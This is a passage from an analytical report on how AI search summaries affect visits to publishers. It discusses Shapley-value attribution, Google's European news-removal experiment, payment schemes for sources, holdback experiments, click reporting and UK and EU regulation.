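Valuing the sources cost about $1.30 per question. Ye and Yoganarasimhan calculate that doing this for all 400 million of Perplexity's monthly queries would cost the company $520 million a month. A cheaper model would reduce that to $8.3 million a month, still about as much as Perplexity's revenue in early 2025.

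Cluster Shapley reduces the amount of computation by grouping reviews with similar content, treating each group as a single source and dividing its value equally among its members. If eight reviews form six groups, the number of combinations falls from 255 to 63. The table compares this method with two simple rules. The errors are differences from the full calculation, in which the average review was worth 1.08 points.

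| Method | Average error (points) | Cost relative to full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.33 | Almost none |
| Shares by relevance to the question | 0.34 | Almost none |
| Cluster Shapley, broad groups | 0.23 | 2% |
| Cluster Shapley, narrow groups | 0.09 | 60% |

Errors in points matter more for payment than percentage errors, which can be huge when a small mistake concerns a nearly worthless review. In points, the two simple rules, equal shares and shares by relevance, are about equally inaccurate. Ye and Yoganarasimhan emphasise the percentage errors, which are 158% for equal shares and 32% for shares by relevance.

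A company could also save money by valuing only a random sample of searches, as Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest. At $1.30 each, 100,000 searches would cost $130,000. That sample might be large enough to pay large publishers accurately, but a small site might appear in only a few of the searches, so its payment would depend heavily on which ones were chosen.

### What a contribution score can miss

The scores measure how much information a summary covers, but a reader may care more about whether the summary is correct. Ye and Yoganarasimhan got similar values when they used Anthropic's Claude as the judge, but they did not check the scores against human readers' judgments. Short reviews of one product are much more alike than the news articles, forum posts and reference pages behind a typical AI Overview.

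The Shapley value does not depend on what the content cost to produce or who published it first. Ye and Yoganarasimhan give the example that a report from a war zone costs far more than one about a local film screening. If a newspaper uncovers a scandal and nine others rewrite the story, each of the ten gets a tenth of the credit. If the system retrieves only the rewrites, the original newspaper gets nothing.

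Copying can even increase a publisher's payment. Suppose the owner of site A opens a second site with the same advice. With the Shapley value, three sites now share the 6 points, so the owner's total rises from 3 to 4, while site C keeps its 4 points. Equal shares would reward the copying more, raising the owner's total from 3.3 to 5 and cutting C's from 3.3 to 2.5. Ye and Yoganarasimhan argue that such manipulation is difficult because AI companies keep their retrieval systems secret, but this secrecy also stops honest publishers from checking their payments.

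The method assigns zero value to an answer written without sources, but a language model may be able to answer some questions, such as when to pull weeds, from its training alone. Subtracting the value of that unaided answer would lower the payments for retrieval, but the owners of the sites whose pages helped train the model would then have a claim to the difference.

### Google's test without European news

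An article can improve an answer without earning Google anything. For example, few advertisers want to appear beside a search about an earthquake. To estimate what news is worth to its business, Google removed European news from some users' search results and measured the change in its advertising revenue. It wanted the figures for negotiations over a 2019 EU law that gives publishers rights over longer previews of their articles. Liu (2025) writes in *Our experiment on the value of European news content* that earlier reports had "vastly" overestimated the value of news to Google.

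The test ran from November 14, 2024 to January 31, 2025 in Belgium, Croatia, Denmark, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. For a random 1% of users, Google removed 13,409 news domains from Search, Google News and the Discover feed. Another 1% saw the usual results. *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content* (Liu, 2025) gives the differences between the two groups over the last four weeks, with margins of error in brackets.

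| Service | Daily users | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.77% (−0.97 to −0.58) | +0.02% (−0.48 to +0.52) |
| Discover | −5.47% (−5.77 to −5.16) | −2.03% (−3.16 to −0.91) |
| Google News | +1.54% (−0.55 to +3.62) | No advertising |
| All Google services | – | −0.03% (−0.49 to +0.43) |

Some people stopped using Search, but its revenue held up. Liu attributes this to users still coming to Google for searches with commercial value. Discover did lose revenue, but it contributes little to Google's total.

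The result for Search does not prove that news is worth nothing. If search advertising in these countries brought in €10 billion a year (an invented figure), a loss of up to €48 million would be within the margin of error. That is small for Google but could be significant for publishers.

The test estimates the value of European news as a group, not the value of any one newspaper. If Google removed only *El País*, most Spanish readers would find the same stories in another paper, and Google would probably lose almost nothing even if news as a whole were very valuable to it. Sites A and B in the lawn example have the same problem. The group figure is the right one if publishers negotiate together and could all withdraw. For a contract with a single publisher, Google would consider what it would lose if only that publisher withdrew.

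### Publishers' objections to the test

Maher (2025), in *Google news revenue research ‘self serving’, ‘pure propaganda’ say industry experts*, collected publishers' responses. Thomas Höppner, a lawyer whose firm is suing Google on behalf of British publishers, argued that the test showed only the strength of Google's monopoly. He said people didn't know that news was missing, had no real alternative to Google and had just ten weeks to change their habits. The consultant David Buttle also objected that Google had told nobody about the test, so people couldn't decide to go elsewhere.

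Experiments normally keep users unaware, because people who knew might behave differently to make a point. But if Google really dropped all European news, newspapers would publicize it widely. The test therefore probably understates how much Google would lose from a public withdrawal. The objection about time is weaker for Search, where the loss of users had levelled off by January. Discover was still losing users, and Liu projected that the loss would reach 7.3%.

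Google also left news from outside the European Economic Area in the results. Infobae, an Argentine news site, was among the sites that gained the most clicks, so some Spanish readers evidently still found news. Daily users of Google News in Spain rose by 11.7%. Liu attributes the gains on Google News to people who went there after they couldn't find news in Search.

Buttle pointed out that counting daily users can hide a fall in searches, since a person who searches once counts as much as one who searches ten times. Google replied that revenue was what mattered and that fewer than 2% of searches are for news. Other critics said that Google also profits from the data it collects on readers. The test partly addressed this by measuring revenue from advertisements on YouTube, Gmail and other companies' sites. For logged-in users, that revenue changed by −0.43%, but the margin of error runs from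 −2.14% to +1.29%, so a sizeable loss is possible.

The test also took place before AI Overviews were a standard part of search in these countries. It measured what Google earns from showing links to news but did not measure what it gains from using news to write answers.

### What current schemes count

Australia's newest law sets payments without measuring any of the three quantities. In August 2026 its parliament approved a levy of 2.5% on the local advertising revenue of Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn. They can avoid it by making deals with eight news businesses, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*. Removing news, as Facebook did in Canada, does not exempt a company from the levy. AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026) reports that the formula for distributing the money gives a 20% loading to regional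 journalists, small and medium publishers and media that serve underrepresented communities. According to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026), no single outlet can receive more than 25% of a company's levy, and the law does not cover AI platforms.

The levy rate is about five times the largest fall in total revenue consistent with Google's European test. If news is worth as little to Google in Australia as in Europe, the levy is better understood as a tax to support journalism than as a price for news.

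In Europe, Google pays publishers for longer previews under agreements that covered more than 4,400 publications by March 2025. Google's *Providing more data about news results in the EU* explains that the payments depend on how often a site appears and how much advertising revenue Google earns on pages with previews. This comes close to paying for the previews' value to Google, but it counts all the advertising revenue on those pages, including what Google would have earned without the previews.

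Under a flat licence, an AI company pays an agreed sum for access to a publisher's work, however much it later uses. OpenAI has made such agreements with several large publishers. A licence can also settle a lawsuit, as one did between the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* and OpenAI. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) lists deals and lawsuits. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) reports that large deals now seem to be slowing, while some AI companies have begun to pay when content appears in their answers. *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) reports that training rights are also becoming a less important part of what publishers sell.

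Under payment per crawl, which the internet company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, a site charges an AI company each time its crawler fetches a page. The amount owed is easy to calculate because both sides can count the requests. But one fetch might support a million answers or none, and a company that stores the page can reuse it without paying again.

Other schemes try to pay sources for what they contribute to answers. ProRata, which runs an AI search service, gives half its revenue to its sources but doesn't publish how it divides the money. In 2026 Google began testing payments to sites whose content "significantly" contributes to answers in Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that publishers see a monthly total but no explanation of how Google calculated it. The Information's *Google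 Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reports roughly 100 participants.

In November 2026, Yahoo became the first company to take out a collective licence that divides money according to how much of a publisher's content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). A publisher may earn less if the product uses its article only to check a fact. The licence can pay the most to publishers that have lost the least from AI answers, because a credited publisher may also get visits from the link.

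| Scheme | What determines the payment | What it doesn't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Australian levy | The company's local advertising revenue | Whether the company uses news |
| European preview payments | Displays and advertising revenue on those pages | Revenue Google would have earned anyway |
| Flat licence | Negotiation | Later use |
| Payment per crawl | Number of pages fetched | Number of answers that use each page |
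| Google's contribution pilot | Google's own assessment | Lost visits |
| Yahoo's collective licence | Amount of use, and credit | Whether another source would have served as well |

None of these schemes pays for lost visits. One reason may be that estimating lost visits requires estimating how many visits a site would have received without AI answers, which the two sides would dispute. A crawler's requests or a page's appearances can simply be counted.

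Paying for each use can also change which sources an AI company chooses. In a policy paper quoted by Press Gazette, Google argues that deals for "specialised, non-public" content are the most likely to last. Google has no free substitute for such content, but it often has one for a public web page. If site A started charging for its advice on weeds and site B did not, Google could drop A without making its answer worse.

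## Use of the measurements in decisions about product design and release

A payment can only make up for visits that sources have already lost to an AI feature. The company that designs the feature influences how many visits they lose. It can also measure the loss better than anyone else, because it controls what each user sees.

### Keeping a random group without the feature

Before release, a company can show a feature to a small random group of users, as Baidu did with 1% of its traffic. After release, it can withhold the feature from a random group, called a *holdback*. Google has the means to do this, since it ran its European news test in a similar way.

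To test AI summaries, Google would have to record which searches in the holdback group would have triggered one, as Agarwal and Sen's extension did. Comparing clicks on those searches between the groups would give the effect each time a summary is displayed, and comparing total visits per person would give the effect of making summaries available. Google could then break the results down by type of query (facts, discussion, a particular website) and type of source (news, reference, forums, shops). It should choose these categories in advance, because if it tested 50, two or three would probably look significant by chance.

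For users, the useful outcomes are how long a task takes, whether they end up with a correct answer and whether they have to search again. For sources, the useful outcomes are total visits, time on the site and subscriptions. Google would need publishers' help to measure subscriptions.

Estimating the loss for a single site takes a very large experiment. Suppose 1% of users are in the holdback and Google compares them with another 1%. A site with a million visits a month from Google would get about 10,000 from each group, so its estimated loss would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A site with 10,000 visits would get about 100 from each group, and the margin would be about 28 points. Small sites would have to rely on an average for similar sites. Agarwal and Sen's experiment was too small to produce even those averages, and a browser extension can't change what people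 see in Google's phone app.

Even a large experiment that withholds summaries from 1% of users can't show how publishers would respond if summaries disappeared, because 1% is too few to affect what publishers write. Google could instead pick several thousand topics and withhold summaries from all users on a random half of them for a year. If sites then published more about those topics than about the others, the difference would estimate how much writing the summaries discourage. Sites that cover topics from both halves would make the comparison less clear.

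Google released its news test to support its position in payment negotiations, and it has not released a comparable test of AI Overviews. An outside auditor would therefore need a list of all relevant tests, so that Google couldn't disclose only the favourable ones. Besides the final percentages, the auditor would need the original plans, the rule that assigned users to groups, and each site's visits from both groups. It would also need saved copies of the results pages to check what replaced the summary. If Google put a featured snippet there, the test would understate the full effect of answering questions on the results page. To protect users' privacy, the auditor could run its calculations on Google's computers and take away only totals.

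### Design choices and the evidence for them

Whether to show an answer is the only one of the main design choices that researchers have tested well.

| Design choice | Varied at random? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Showing an AI summary | Yes | About 40% fewer clicks on the searches affected |
| Position on the page | Only in a study of opinions | Unknown for clicks |
| Length | Only for news excerpts, in the Newscron app | Longer excerpts drew fewer clicks |
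| Number and design of links | No published test | Unknown |
| Follow-up questions | Only by forcing people into AI Mode | Fewer clicks, but many people left the group |

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, Overviews at the top of the page reduced clicks the most, but Google had chosen their position. To test the effect of position, Google could move a random half of the summaries it would normally put first to below the third ordinary result. According to Radsch, the losses in clicks were concentrated among the top three results.

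The Newscron result is a poor guide to how long an AI summary should be. A longer news excerpt reveals more of the article, but a five-word summary can fully answer a question about a date. Shortening summaries might therefore restore few visits to sources for factual searches and more for complicated ones.

*Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Google added more links within the text of its answers, along with previews of the sites. Better links alone are unlikely to make up for the clicks lost to Overviews. In Agarwal and Sen's revised results, 1,000 searches with an Overview led to about 370 clicks, 250 fewer than with it hidden. Radsch puts the share of clicks from links inside the Overview at about 7%, which would be 26 of the 370. If clicks on other links stayed the same, clicks on Overview links would have to rise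 more than tenfold to restore the total. A test of new links should also count all clicks, because a more attractive citation may only draw readers who would otherwise have used the ordinary link to the same page.

To test the effect of follow-up questions, Google could show everyone the same summary and give a randomly chosen half of users a box for asking more. The fall in Reddit's gains after AI Mode launched suggests that the box would reduce visits to discussion sites, but that evidence is based on timing alone. The test should count visits per person rather than per search, since a conversation can replace several searches.

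### What the new click reports measure

Google's Search Console reports on AI features, updated in December 2026, list clicks and *impressions*, the number of times a feature showed a link to the site. Schwartz explains that the reports group queries into topics. Google says it can't list individual queries for privacy reasons, because so many are unique. One report covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, and another covers the AI features in Discover.

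The click-through rates are easy to misread. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's John Mueller clarified that a link hidden in an expandable section counts as an impression only when a user opens that section. Suppose 1,000 people see an answer that cites a page in a hidden list of sources, 50 open the list and 5 click the link. The reported rate is 10%, although only 0.5% of the people who saw the answer visited the page.

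Google's statement that half of sites get a higher click-through rate from AI features than from Search overall has a similar weakness. A site's overall rate includes its low-ranked listings, which hardly anyone clicks. A page that used to be the top result might lose half its visitors to a summary and still have an AI click-through rate above the site's average.

Early checks by outsiders are less favourable than Google's statement. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) describes a check of ten sites in which the combined click-through rate for AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half the rate for web search. Wilson-Beales found that AI impressions had risen on every site he checked, while click-through rates had fallen on most. In Discover, AI features accounted for a large share of most publishers' visibility but a much smaller share of their clicks. He warns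 that Google may be showing AI features in Discover for stories that would have drawn few clicks anyway.

The reports can't include visits that a summary prevented, no matter how Google defines the rates. In Agarwal and Sen's data, for every 1,000 affected searches, users clicked links inside Overviews 26 times and clicked other links about 276 fewer times. The reports would show the 26 clicks but not the drop in clicks on other links.

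Google could add an estimate, based on a holdback, of how many visits each large site would get without AI features. For smaller sites, it could give an average for similar sites.

### Requirements in the UK and the EU

Some publishers asked Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, to make Google provide figures on how AI features affect their traffic compared with ordinary search. The CMA did not add this requirement in its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (June 3, 2026). It considered impressions, clicks and click-through rates enough for publishers to decide whether to opt out, but those figures don't show how many visits a publisher would lose by doing so.

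The binding text is the CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, most of which came into force on December 3, 2026. It covers AI output shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. Google must let publishers withhold their pages from AI training and from use in AI answers. For Google's search features, publishers must be able to do this for a section of a site and, from March 3, 2027, for a single page. Google must also credit sources clearly and give readers a clear way to reach them, and it must not penalise publishers for opting out.

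The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* add that a site that opts out should not lose its ordinary snippets. The CMA also expects Google to make clicks from AI features identifiable, so that publishers can check whether those visitors stay or subscribe. Publishers could then use their own data to test Google's claims about click quality.

Google does not have to report separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, though many publishers asked for them. It told the CMA that the two increasingly work as one experience and that separate figures would be less reliable. Without them, publishers can't see whether a conversation in AI Mode sends them fewer readers than a single summary in AI Overviews.

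Google's first compliance report is due by January 3, 2027. The CMA's *Notice under Section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires it to include the number of publishers using the controls and the methods and results of any audits. Google does not have to run a holdback. The CMA decided against an initial independent audit, but it can commission expert reports later and demand information from Google. It plans to monitor clicks and referrals to see whether the rules help publishers keep their traffic. Without a comparison group, those figures will be as hard to interpret as publishers' own. The CMA could instead demand the results of Google's experiments.

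The European Commission has not imposed equivalent duties, and its investigation into Google's use of publishers' pages is still open. In the summer of 2026, the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's opt-out, with replies due by August 28 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). Five French publisher groups complained in October, adding evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on July 22 (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

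Two other EU measures are easy to confuse with rules for publishers. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), the European Commission found that Google ranks its own services, such as shopping and flights, too favourably. The finding does not cover AI Overviews, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026). Another order makes Google share search data with rival search engines and chatbots, not with publishers (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*).

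### A release decision

Suppose a search company is deciding whether to show summaries on a million searches a day. Agarwal and Sen's results imply that sources would lose about 250,000 visits each day. If users' time is worth $15 an hour (an invented figure), saving one second per search is worth about $4,170 a day. The table shows how much time the summaries would have to save for its value to equal the sources' loss.

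| Value of a visit | Daily loss to sources | Time saved per search to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $2,500 | 0.6 seconds |
| 3 cents | $7,500 | 1.8 seconds |
| 7 cents | $17,500 | 4.2 seconds |
| 20 cents | $50,000 | 12 seconds |

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a visit to a site like Wikipedia is worth 1 to 3 cents in advertising. A publisher that sells subscriptions might earn 7 cents per visit. A value of 20 cents might be reasonable if visits also pay for new articles that benefit other readers.

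The average time saved is unknown, and it could easily fall on either side of these thresholds. With Overviews, about 19 more searches in every 100 ended without a click. If each of those saved 30 seconds, the average saving would be 5.7 seconds per search. But people making the other 81 searches may also read the summary. If they each spend 5 seconds on it, the average saving drops to about 1.7 seconds, which is enough to justify release if a visit is worth 1 cent but not quite enough at 3 cents. If they each spend only 3 seconds, the average saving is about 3.3 seconds, and release is justified at 3 cents too.

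Agarwal and Sen's satisfaction ratings can't show whether search times differed by one or two seconds, and timing the searches in their experiment might not have shown it either. If search times typically varied by 90 seconds, their roughly 15,000 affected searches in each group would give a margin of error of about two seconds either way. Reducing it to 0.2 seconds would take a hundred times as many searches, which Google could easily collect but others would find very hard to get.

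Google would still have to interpret search times correctly, because a short search may mean that someone gave up or believed a wrong answer. It could ask a random sample of users to look up facts it already knows, with and without summaries, and measure how long they take to find the correct answer.

### Releasing despite lost visits, or holding back

A loss of visits alone does not justify keeping a useful product from people. A better encyclopedia takes readers from a worse one, and nobody owns the facts in either. Part of what publishers lose is not lost to society, because advertisers can spend the money elsewhere. Reid says Google's data show that people are happier with AI search. If that is right, Google could release the summaries and pay sources for their losses. At 3 cents a visit, this would cost three-quarters of a cent per affected search.

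Withholding AI answers from search results might not preserve visits to source sites, because users could switch to chatbots, which have sent readers to other sites far less often than Google has. Google raised a related objection with the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), arguing that parts of the British rules could restrict it more heavily than its AI rivals.

The first reason for restraint is that the loss of clicks is much better documented than the benefit to users. Google also makes the release decision but doesn't bear most of the sources' losses, and a source can't avoid those losses by opting out on its own. Users lose some time while a release is delayed, but releasing too early could do more lasting damage, because a newspaper that has closed or a forum that has lost its experts may not recover even if the company later changes its design.

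A company can show AI summaries for some searches and not others. The case for showing them is stronger for settled facts, such as when to pull weeds, because the answer will still be available if fewer people write about it next year. A summary of last night's council meeting depends on a reporter whose newspaper may need the visits, so saving readers a second or two is a much weaker reason to show it.
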